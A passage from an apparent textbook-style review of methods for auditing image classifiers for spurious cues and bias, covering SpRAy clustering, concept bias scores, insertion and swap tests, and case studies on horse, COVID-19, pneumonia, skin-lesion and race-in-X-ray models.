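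Correlated inputs cause a different problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking that covers every pair of such inputs can be both faithful and stable. Suppose one training run produces a network that relies mostly on the tag, and another produces an equally accurate network that relies mostly on the lesion. A faithful ranking has to change between them. An auditor of one deployed model can accept this instability, but should repeat the explanation whenever the developers retrain the model. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions of correlated inputs, and that attributing to groups of features can avoid this problem.

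### Questions that direct testing can answer

An auditor can answer the questions in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem by changing the input and running the model again. Suppose the score can't change by more than L per unit of an input, and the auditor wants to know whether it changes by at least ε when that input moves by up to δ. Testing n random changes never raises a false alarm, and its worst-case sensitivity is

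1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))^n

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each trial has at least a 40% chance of detecting the change, so five trials have at least a 92% chance. The number of runs needed rises steeply if several inputs must change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that, for ten pixels of a watermark, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect the change more than 90% of the time.

Many questions in a bias audit need only a swap test, because the auditor already knows which change to make. For example, an auditor can check whether changing "she" to "he" in a biography changes a classifier's label. This takes only two runs of the model, and the result doesn't depend on a baseline or an attribution rule. But the auditor must be able to run the model on inputs they choose, which a company may not allow. Whoever controls a model can manipulate its explanations to hide bias, so an outside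 auditor needs access to more than explanations.

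## Searching many explanations for a bias nobody suspected

A few explanations may not be enough to make an auditor suspect an unknown cue, because each covers a single decision and a heatmap can't highlight a cue that isn't in the image. If a cue occurs in one image in five, ten heatmaps chosen at random will miss it about 11% of the time. If it occurs in one image in a hundred, they will miss it 90% of the time. The auditor would need about 300 heatmaps for a 95% chance of getting at least one image containing the rarer cue, and would still have to notice it.

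Researchers have therefore developed software that sorts the explanations of hundreds or thousands of decisions into a few patterns, which a person then examines.

### Grouping heatmaps by similarity

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. If a model relies on the same cue in many images, the heatmaps for those images should resemble one another even if the images don't. The procedure is as follows:

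1. Compute a heatmap for every image of one class, using layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size. Lapuschkin and colleagues added up the relevance in each cell of a 20 by 20 grid, and got similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.
3. Build a graph with one point per heatmap. Connect two heatmaps if either is among the k most similar to the other, where k is the logarithm of the number of heatmaps (about 6 for 500 heatmaps).
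4. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, L = D − W. The matrix W holds the weights of the connections, and D holds each heatmap's total weight on its diagonal.
5. Use the eigenvectors to sort the heatmaps into clusters, and look at examples from each cluster.

An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers, one per heatmap, that L scales by a constant, called the eigenvalue. L has one eigenvalue of 0 for each separate piece of the graph. Suppose there are four heatmaps, and the only connections are between the first two and between the last two, each with weight 1. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros indicate two clusters.

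Real clusters usually have some links between them. If a connection of weight 0.1 joins the second heatmap to the third, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.1. The jump from 0.095 to 2, called an eigengap, still indicates two clusters. The eigenvector for 0.095 is roughly (1, 0.9, −0.9, −1), so its signs separate the two pairs. With hundreds of heatmaps, a standard clustering algorithm groups them using the first few eigenvectors.

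### The horse classifier that read a copyright tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues studied two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises small patches of an image statistically and is not a neural network. The other was a deep neural network first trained on a much larger collection of images. On horses, the Fisher vector model had an average precision of 80.5% and the neural network 81.6%. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks the right images above the others. These scores gave no reason to think that the models worked differently.

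Heatmaps showed that the neural network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's was concentrated on a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures carry such a tag, and researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, but the neural network was almost unaffected. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector model classified the car as a horse.

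The researchers had already found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, so for SpRAy the horses were a test with a known answer. It sorted the Fisher vector model's heatmaps into four clusters:

- a horse and rider
- the tag in upright photographs
- the tag in wide photographs
- hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding

The tag probably formed two clusters because SpRAy compares relevance position by position, and the tag's position depends on the shape of the photograph. A cue that appears in a different place in every image would be harder to find with SpRAy. When the researchers applied the same procedure to the photographs themselves, or to the neural network's heatmaps, they found only one main cluster. The four clusters therefore reflected how the Fisher vector model used the photographs rather than how the photographs looked.

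The neural network's aeroplane class is better evidence that pooling explanations can reveal an unsuspected cue. The network accepted only square images, so the developers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their edges. For aeroplanes, this usually added plain blue strips. The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing anything wrong. SpRAy then produced a small cluster of aeroplane images with strong relevance along the top and bottom edges.

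To check this, they padded the images in other ways. Every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score for pictures of aeroplanes. Random noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it much less than a random colour. Padding pictures of other objects with a suitable plain colour raised their aeroplane scores. This was a minor fault, because the network mostly relied on the aeroplanes themselves, but people had looked for it and missed it.

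The eigenvalues can also help an auditor decide which classes to examine first, because a small second eigenvalue indicates well-separated clusters. Horses had the smallest second eigenvalue of the 20 classes for the Fisher vector model. Boats had the second smallest, and the model relied on the water instead of the boat to classify them. Aeroplanes had the third smallest for the neural network.

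Lapuschkin and colleagues also tried to find the cues without explanations. Comparing the two models' accuracy class by class singled out birds, dogs and sheep, but not horses, boats or aeroplanes. They then compared how many horses each model recognised in pictures with and without hurdles. Both models did better with hurdles, which suggested that both relied on them. The heatmaps supported this for the Fisher vector model, but showed that the neural network relied on the horses themselves, which photographers had often caught head-on in mid-jump. The comparison had not separated the effect of the hurdle from that of the pose. An auditor could also have discovered this by editing the hurdles out of the pictures, but would first have had to think of hurdles as a possible cue.

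### How well the clusters match a known cue

Delzer and Bender measured how accurately SpRAy recovers a cue that researchers already know about. They wanted to use its clusters as the group labels that several methods for correcting a model require. Four of their five datasets had 1,000 images each and came in two versions. In the first version, the cue matched the class in 98% of the images, which left two small groups of 10 images each. In the second, only one group was that small. The table gives the range of accuracy across the groups. A group's accuracy is the share of the images SpRAy placed in it that belonged there.

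| Dataset | Cue | Two small groups | One small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares (artificial) | Background brightness | 81.8–100% | 98.4–100% |
| CelebA, smiling or not | Boldness of a watermark | 20.0–99.4% | No usable labels |
| CelebA, blond or not | Gender | No usable labels | No usable labels |
| Camelyon17, tissue with or without cancer | Colour cast of a hospital's images | 72.7–99.6% (one class only) | 64.5–99.8% |

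On the fifth dataset, microscope images of ovarian follicles with follicle size as a naturally occurring cue, accuracy ranged from 63.4% to 96.5%.

The lowest figure, 20%, is for unsmiling faces with a bold watermark. SpRAy placed 30 images in this group, and only 6 belonged there. This is too inaccurate for training a corrected model, but less of a problem for finding a cue, because only 2% of the unsmiling faces had a bold watermark and the cluster contained ten times that share. The watermark was also harder to detect than the copyright tag in the horse pictures, because every image had a watermark and only its boldness varied.

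In other respects, the table overstates how well SpRAy would work in a real audit. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, possibly because the groups differed so much in size, so Delzer and Bender drew the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional maps of the heatmaps, knowing which cue they were looking for. They also had to choose which layer of the network to compute the attributions at. By trial and error, they found that a middle layer worked best for brightness and one of the last layers for most other cues. They could not choose a layer by how clear its heatmaps were, since some clear heatmaps led to poor clusters and some unclear ones led to good clusters. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who did not know the cue could have reproduced their results.

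They attribute the failure on gender to its complexity, since a network has to combine many facial features to recognise it. The method may also have failed because the network relied only partly on gender. In the version with two small groups, its average group accuracy was 73%, compared with 51% for the network that relied on brightness. SpRAy groups images by how the model uses them, so partial reliance on a cue may not produce distinct clusters.

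SpRAy also found cues that Delzer and Bender had not planned. In Camelyon17, it grouped some images by a black bar that covered part of the picture and appeared only in images of healthy tissue from one hospital. In the hair-colour task, it often grouped faces by background colour. The researchers treated these clusters as distractions because they needed labels for the planned cues, but an auditor looking for unsuspected biases would want to find them. Delzer and Bender did not test whether the networks' decisions depended on either cue. Such a test would be necessary because, with only 1,000 images, some features will correlate with the class by chance.

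### Starting from the model's mistakes

Vitry and colleagues search for biases among the images that a model gets wrong. The auditor needs a set of images with correct class labels but does not need group labels. The method ranks the concepts that matrix factorisation finds in a layer's activations.

The ranking depends on a difference between real evidence and spurious cues. Suppose a model fails to recognize a waterbird standing in a forest. The bird is in the picture, so the error is probably due to the missing water. If the model mistakes a landbird on a lake for a waterbird, the error is probably due to the water. The change that corrects the error should therefore add the concept "water" in the first case and remove it in the second.

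To find that change, the method computes the gradient of the loss L, which measures the error relative to the correct label, and takes one step against it:

a′ = a − d·∇_a L

Here a stands for the image's activations and d for the size of the step. The network's weights stay the same. The method then works out which concepts are active, meaning present in any amount, before and after the step. For each class and concept, it computes

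E_FN = share of false negatives with the concept active after the step − share before
E_FP = share of false positives with the concept active before the step − share after
S = ½·(E_FN + E_FP)

A false negative is an image of the class that the model missed, and a false positive is an image that the model wrongly assigned to the class. Suppose a model misses 20 waterbirds, and the water concept is active in 4 of them before the step and in 18 after it. Then E_FN is 14/20, or 0.7. If the concept is active in 9 of 10 false positives before the step and in 3 after it, E_FP is 0.6, so the bias score S is 0.65.

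Vitry and colleagues treat a concept as a bias if its score is above 0.55. They based this threshold partly on Waterbirds, where the patches that best represented such concepts were on average more than 80% background. But a score above the threshold doesn't prove bias. When they trained models on coloured digits whose colour did not predict the digit, an average of one to two concepts per model still scored above 0.55, and removing these concepts made the models worse.

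On Waterbirds, the concepts that passed had an average correlation of 0.39 with the background, compared with 0.15 for the rest. On CelebA, the concepts that passed correlated only weakly with gender, at 0.16, which was hardly higher than the 0.12 for the rest.

The researchers then removed the identified concepts from the activations of new images, without retraining the models. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen concepts. The table gives the resulting worst-group accuracy.

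| Concepts removed | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 43.4% |
| Those with a score above 0.55 | 63.8% | 53.8% |
| Random ones | 43.7% | 45.4% |

The gains were 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA. The comparison with random removal is less certain on CelebA because the control results varied widely between runs. On digits whose colour predicted the digit, removing the identified concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the images used for the audit. The colour concepts may also have contained information about shape. Methods that use group labels and retrain the model do much better, with published figures of 87 to 93% on Waterbirds (for a larger network) and 81 to 89% on CelebA.

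On CelebA, removing concepts that barely correlate with gender still helped the worst-performing group, which is a little odd. Vitry and colleagues attribute this to the concepts being partial proxies for gender. The patches show hair, lips, eye make-up and dark backgrounds. But an auditor who sees patches of long blond hair, automatically labelled "human hair", could easily conclude that a hair-colour classifier is working as it should.

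The method also needs enough informative errors to analyse. If the audit images have the same skew as the training data, few of them will show waterbirds in forests or landbirds on lakes, so there will be few such errors. The cue must also appear in some of the audit images, or the factorisation can't produce a concept for it. Some concepts turned up only occasionally, such as one for coastlines that appeared in about a fifth of the runs, so it makes sense to repeat the analysis.

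### Tracing a decision to the training images

Sometimes a model makes a mistake because a cue is missing. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) added a red square to the corner of training pictures of sheep, then trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows. The network learned to rely on the square and often classified sheep without one as cows. For one such error, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep and could not have highlighted the square, because the picture didn't contain one.

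Their method, training feature attribution, looks for the cue in the training images instead. It first scores how strongly each training image is related to the decision:

S = cos(∇_w L(training image), ∇_w L(test image))

The two gradients describe how the network's weights w would have to change to reduce the loss on each image. If S is close to 1, a training step on the training image would also reduce the loss on the test image, and if S is negative, the step would increase it. The method then computes the gradient of S with respect to the pixels of the training image, which produces a heatmap of the regions that matter for this decision. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the heatmap highlighted the square.

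A regression small enough to solve exactly shows what the method should recover. The correct rule is y = x1 + x2, but every training point except (0,2) has x2 = 0. With a penalty of strength 1 on large weights, the model predicts 0.8 for the new point (0,1), where the right answer is 1. The entire 0.8 comes from the second coordinate of (0,2), since no other training point gives information about x2.

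Bacha and George also tested the heatmaps on a network trained on small photographs. They took 1,000 pairs, each with a test image and an influential image that the network had not trained on. In each influential image, they kept only the 20% of pixels with the highest attributions, then trained the network for one step on what remained. The loss on the test image fell by 0.08 on average, but rose by 0.08 when they kept a random 20% of the pixels instead. The difference was no longer significant once they kept 70% of the pixels.

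In another experiment, they added a coloured patch to a varying share of the training pictures of dogs. As this share rose, the network misclassified more of the ship pictures that had the patch, and more of the highlighted area in the training images lay on the patch.

These tests suggest that the heatmaps identify pixels that matter, but in both patch experiments the researchers already knew the cue. Tracing also starts from a single decision, so an auditor searching for unknown cues would have to trace many errors. It requires access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have. An auditor with the training images could also apply SpRAy to them, which might reveal the red square because it is in the same place in every picture. Tracing has the advantage of connecting the cue to a particular mistake.

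### Deciding whether a pattern is legitimate

All of these methods end with a set of pictures, and a person has to recognise what they have in common and decide whether the model should be using it. Software can suggest a name for the pattern, as Vitry and colleagues' labelling program did, but the decision requires knowledge that the data don't contain. Lapuschkin and colleagues note that within their collection of photographs, a copyright tag is good evidence of a horse. People object to the model relying on such tags because they know that horses elsewhere don't have them.

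Judging whether a cluster of heatmaps reveals a bias is harder in specialised fields. Delzer and Bender used images of follicles at two stages of maturity. The stage depends on the layers of cells around the follicle, not on its size. But growing follicles are usually larger, so a cluster of heatmaps that highlighted size might look reasonable to a layperson. Delzer and Bender conclude that every correction method they tested needs an expert, either to interpret clusters or to judge altered images.

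Whether a strategy counts as a fault can also depend on what the model is for. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a neural network that had learned to play a pinball video game better than people do. The heatmaps showed that it ignored the flippers. It scored by nudging the table so that the ball passed over the same switch repeatedly. This is a sensible way to maximise the score in the video game, but a real pinball machine would soon end the turn. The heatmaps contain no information about what the developers wanted the network to learn.

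## Confirming by experiment that the model relies on the suspected cue

A heatmap, or a cluster of heatmaps, gives an auditor a hypothesis, for example that a network uses a hospital tag. To test it, the auditor changes only that cue in a set of inputs and records how the decisions change. The test requires no access to the model beyond running it on edited inputs, but someone must first identify the cue. Changing only the cue is easy for a tag but hard for skin tone or the texture of an X-ray.

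### Adding the cue and removing it

The insertion test adds the cue to inputs that lack it. (It is unrelated to the insertion test for explanations, which restores pixels to a blank image.) Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, defined a score for it. If j is the class that the cue predicts in the training data, then

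score = P[ decision(x with cue) = j | x lacks the cue and decision(x) ≠ j ]

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 X-rays without a tag, and the model diagnoses disease in 200 of them. Those 200 can't switch to "diseased", so the auditor sets them aside and pastes the tag into the other 800. If the model now diagnoses disease in 680 of those, the score is 680/800, or 0.85. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as relying on a cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and for all three cues they tested (a tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background). These limits are conventions, and many real models probably fall between them.

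A pasted tag might also change a decision because it covers part of a lung or looks unfamiliar, so the auditor should repeat the test with a meaningless patch of the same size. If that patch switches 40 of the 800 images, only about 640 of the switches are due to the tag itself. Recording the average change in the model's output is also useful. A cue that raises the predicted probability of disease from 10% to 40% changes no decisions if the threshold is 50%, so its score is 0.

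In the reverse test, the auditor removes the cue from inputs that the model assigns to class j and counts how many leave the class. Both tests give 1 in the small X-ray network, but their results can differ. If an image has two redundant hospital marks, removing one changes nothing, as with occlusion, but adding one to an unmarked image always switches the decision. If a network requires both a lesion and a tag, adding tags to healthy patients' images has no effect, while removing them from sick patients' images changes every diagnosis. An auditor should run both tests where possible, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the copyright tag.

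### COVID-19 detectors that used markers and shoulders

In 2020, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) trained networks in the same way. The positive images came from one collection and the negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. This comparison revealed a fault without using any explanation method, but it did not identify the cue the networks relied on.

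The researchers then computed heatmaps with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. The heatmaps often highlighted the edges of the image, the shoulders, and the laterality markers that label the left or right side of the body. They also trained a generative model to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. This model often altered the markers and the edges of the image too.

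To test the markers, they swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size and computed

p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of random swaps and r is how many of them had a larger effect than the markers. For the positive image, no random swap did, so p is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. For the negative image, p was 0.005, which corresponds to four. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57, also with a p of 0.005.

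The heatmaps suggested what to edit, and the swaps showed that the edits had a large effect. But these figures describe individual images, so they don't show how many diagnoses depended on a marker. An insertion score would have measured that.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that such systems should be explained before clinics use them. Their best argument is that testing at other hospitals can miss a cue that is also present there. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets, so a network that relied on positioning could keep some of its accuracy elsewhere.

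### Pneumonia detectors and the hospital

In an earlier study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) changed the training data instead of the images. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. The rate of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital but 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health.

They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a random image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Ranking the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH by hospital alone gave 0.861. A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from the NIH alone, where recognising the hospital could not help.

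The researchers trained a second network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals. Its activation maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. But cropping out the token would not have removed the cue, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

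The researchers then assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every group, and only the share of cases from each hospital varied. They trained a network on each group and tested it on new images from the same two hospitals and from a third.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, third hospital |
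|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on images from the hospitals they had trained on. None of this improvement carried over to the third hospital, which had only 39 cases of pneumonia. The differences within the last column could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between the last two columns is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue.

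The evidence that the pneumonia detector relied on the token is weaker. The activation maps came from the network that identified hospitals, and the experiment did not add tokens to the detector's images or remove them. Delzer and Bender repeat the common summary that the detector relied on hospital markers, but this goes somewhat beyond what Zech and colleagues tested. The Zech design also requires training new networks, so it shows what a training process tends to produce rather than how a particular finished model behaves.

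### Models trained without labels

Developers often train a small classifier on the activations of a foundation model, which has learned from a large collection of data without labels for the task. Every classifier built on a foundation model can inherit its spurious cues. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, investigated why such models represent two images as similar, using an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation that divides the similarity among pairs of features, one from each image.

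PubMedCLIP, a medical foundation model, rated X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because of written annotations that appeared in both images. A classifier built on this model had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, but it misclassified 40% of the negative images from the more varied of its two data sources as COVID-19. CLIP, a general-purpose model, rated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. When Kauffmann and colleagues inserted the logo into every picture in a test with eight kinds of truck, so that it no longer distinguished them, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. The explanation alone could not have shown that most of the accuracy didn't depend on the logo.

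The researchers also examined a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which compares photographs pixel by pixel with pictures of flawless products. Ordinary heatmaps mostly highlighted the defects, along with some of the background. When the researchers also divided the relevance by spatial frequency, they found that the background contribution came from very fine detail. They then switched to a smoother method of resizing the photographs, which removes such detail. The detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, even though the image quality had improved. Without the explanation, few auditors would have thought to test the resizing method.

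### Swapping a name

For decisions about people, an auditor can submit the same application under two names. Suppose a model reads 1,000 job applications, each once with a man's name and once with a woman's. It accepts 60 only under the man's name and 20 only under the woman's. The decisions differ for 80 applications, or 8%, and men's names have a net advantage of 40 acceptances, or 4 percentage points. Language models may give different answers to identical inputs, so the auditor should submit some unchanged copies for comparison. This random variation inflates the 8% but tends to cancel out in the 4-point difference. Using several names per group is also sensible, because a name can suggest age or social class as well as gender.

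A swap test can miss a bias that works through proxies. In the postcode model from the discussion of Shapley values, for example, the test would correctly show that the race entry has no effect, but an auditor who stopped there would miss the largest possible gap between the groups.

Proxies can be hard to recognise. *Bias in vital signs* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from their vital signs alone. Changing the name or race in a medical record would not remove that information.

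Image data may have no entry for the suspected cue that can be swapped. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) describes a skin-image model whose training labels depended on skin tone, even among images of the same disease. For erythema, a reddening of the skin, the odds ratio between skin-tone groups was 0.17 in the human annotations and 0.25 in the model's predictions (1 would mean no difference). The model never received the patients' skin type as an input, so it must have picked up the pattern from the images.

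Swapping the proxies along with the name only partly solves the problem, because two applicants who differ in name, postcode and school may also differ in ways that legitimately matter. An auditor should report both the result of the swap and the gap in outcomes between real groups, since they measure different things.

### Counterfactuals made by generative models

Generative models can make edits that are difficult to make by hand, such as giving a mole more even pigmentation. They can also propose the edit, so the auditor doesn't have to name a cue first. The goal is to find an image x′ that

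minimises distance(x, x′), provided that x′ looks real and the model's decision on x′ differs from its decision on x

An expert then compares x′ with the original and judges whether the change should matter.

The small X-ray network shows why x′ has to look real. For the input (1,1), the nearest point with a different diagnosis is (0.7, 0.4), a partly faded lesion beside a partly faded tag, which no patient's X-ray contains. Among the four inputs that can occur, the nearest with a different diagnosis is (1,0), where only the tag has been removed, so the tag is the cue. In large image networks, the nearest point is often the original image plus a faint pattern of noise, and an expert can learn nothing from it.

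In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues trained generators with penalties for images that looked unreal, images that didn't produce the intended prediction, and images from which the generator couldn't recover the original. The third penalty keeps the changes small. The researchers reduced its weight from the usual 100 to 3 so that people could see the differences, so the changes are not the smallest possible.

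The method can go wrong in several ways. In an earlier version, the generator had to make its "malignant" images resemble real images that the classifier labeled malignant. It could therefore add anything typical of those images, such as a ruler, even if it had no effect on the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues instead required only that the generated images resemble real images in general. A generator can also fail to reproduce fine details such as hair, so an expert can't discover that they affect the decision. And it can change two things at once, making it impossible to tell which one changed the decision.

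### An audit of skin cancer classifiers

DeGrave and colleagues audited five classifiers of skin lesions, including two smartphone apps. For each classifier, they trained one generator on ordinary photographs and another on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument. Training each of the ten generators took between a week and a month on one graphics processor. From each original image, the generator made one version that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. Two dermatologists, who did not know which was which, described the differences in their own words, giving thousands of responses in total.

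The most frequent difference was darker pigmentation of the lesion, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. The versions also differed in the pinkness of the surrounding skin, in hair and in skin texture. For some features, it is hard to judge whether a model should rely on them. Brown spots on the surrounding skin, for example, can reflect sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma, but are not part of any established diagnostic guideline. The researchers considered dependence on lighting or colour balance almost certainly undesirable.

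They then tested the effect of pinkness directly by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images. A pinker tint made one classifier, DeepDerm, more likely to predict a benign lesion and another, Scanoma, more likely to predict a malignant one, as the generated images had suggested. The largest effect was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. This experiment was possible because software can change an image's colour without altering anything else. Most of the other features could not be reliably edited separately, so the evidence for them comes only from the generated images.

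One untested feature, darker surrounding skin, could indicate discrimination. In ordinary photographs, it was the second most frequent difference and consistently appeared in the malignant versions. It was most prominent for a classifier trained only on images of light skin. The change could represent a darker skin tone, a shadow or a different camera setting, and the generators may not separate these. Whatever the cause, the result could affect patients with dark skin, because cameras often reproduce dark skin tones less accurately. The dermatologists noticed this pattern without looking for it, which supports the use of explanations. Researchers could separate the possible causes by photographing the same patients under different lighting.

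Developers can also use generated counterfactuals as training data to correct a model.

### Race in X-rays, a cue that nobody could see

Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to do so, and they reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. The researchers then removed one possible cue after another:

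- Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55. Age, sex, disease and body build combined gave about 0.65.
- After they removed the information about bone density from the images, the AUC for Black patients was still 0.96 in one collection.
- Removing any one cell of a 3 by 3 grid made little difference, and in most cases a single cell was almost as good as the whole image.
- Covering the regions highlighted by heatmaps lowered the AUC, but it remained at 0.67 or above.

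The heatmaps contributed little here because the information was spread over the whole image. Neither they nor the experiments identified a specific cue.

Later studies partly explain how models predict race from medical images. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite work that predicted race from an X-ray's distribution of grey levels alone, and other work that found that technical settings, such as the direction of the beam, made a major contribution. *RadDiff* (2026) also attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors, based on descriptions of how X-rays of White and Asian patients differ. Explanation was more useful for heart scans. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports that heatmaps of a race classifier mostly highlighted regions outside the heart, and that cropping the scans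 tightly around the heart reduced the classifier's accuracy almost to chance. Cropping the training images of a separate model that outlines the heart reduced that model's racial bias but didn't eliminate it.

Researchers trained all these classifiers to predict race, so the results don't show that a network trained to detect disease uses race. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Yeonsu Kim, Yangwon Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this on 230,697 X-rays. They took the activations of six foundation models, subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from a patient characteristic, and trained new disease classifiers on the remainder. This is a reverse test inside the network, similar in purpose to replacing a feature's activation in a language model.

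| Characteristic | AUC for recognising it | Fall in diagnostic AUC after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The models encoded sex and race strongly, but removing this information hardly affected the diagnoses. Heart failure was harder to recognise, but removing it affected the diagnoses far more. Diagnostic AUC still differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, and removing race together with related heart conditions did not narrow this gap. The gap corresponded to differences in how common the findings were in each group.

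This test probably understates the use of race. A nonlinear classifier could still predict race from the edited activations with an AUC of 0.91. Kim and colleagues also trained new disease classifiers after each removal, and these could learn to use other evidence, as in the tests that delete inputs and retrain. However, race and sex again had the smallest effects of the five characteristics tested in a separate check that used a nonlinear removal method.

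Sutariya and Petersen tried removing the cue by cropping the images to the lungs. On X-rays from another hospital, the AUC for recognising race from a diagnostic network's activations fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while diagnostic AUC hardly changed. On images from the hospital that supplied the training data, cropping did not reduce race recognition. Blacking out everything around the lungs lowered the AUC for race further, to 0.566 at the other hospital, but diagnostic AUC there also fell, from 0.742 to 0.696.

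## Whether people find bias with the help of explanations

Most cases in which an explanation exposed a bias come from researchers who knew the methods well and published a success. These cases show that explanations can work, but not how often they help someone who receives a finished model and doesn't know what is wrong with it. Adebayo and colleagues examined that situation in the 2022 study that introduced the insertion score. In their example, an engineer has to check a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and has no reason to suspect that the network relies on a hospital tag.

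### Planted cues in X-rays and photographs of dogs

The researchers planted cues so that they would know the right answer. They used three tasks: sorting X-rays of children's hands into five age groups, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and telling apart ten breeds of dog. In each task they added a cue to the training images of one class, either a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In one version of the hand task, for example, the tag "MGH" marked the class "pre-puberty". Insertion scores confirmed that these networks relied on the cue. The researchers also trained normal networks for comparison.

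They tested heatmaps from four attribution methods, TCAV (which measures a class's sensitivity to a concept that the user has chosen) and influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on the model's loss for a given image. They then compared explanations in three ways:

- **Known cue:** how closely the biased network's explanation of an image with the cue matches the ideal one, which highlights only the cue. High values are good.
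- **Unknown cue:** how similar the biased and normal networks' explanations are for images without the cue. An auditor who doesn't know the cue may have only such images. If the value is high, the explanations give no warning.
- **False alarm:** how similar the two networks' explanations are for images with the cue. If the value is high, a normal network can look biased.

For heatmaps, they measured similarity with an index of how alike two pictures look, which is 1 for identical pictures. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The results for the hand X-rays were:

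| Method | Known cue: tag | Known cue: blur | Unknown cue: tag | Unknown cue: blur | False alarm: tag | False alarm: blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

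The heatmaps located the tag fairly well but not the blur. Guided Backpropagation matched the tag best and also had the highest false-alarm value. This is expected of a method that traces outlines, because a printed tag has sharp edges whether or not the network uses it.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that nobody would notice an unknown cue from the heatmaps. By their own rule of thumb, though, values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the biased and normal networks' heatmaps were only weakly similar, so they did differ. But two normal networks with different starting weights can also produce different heatmaps, and an auditor usually has one network and nothing to compare it with.

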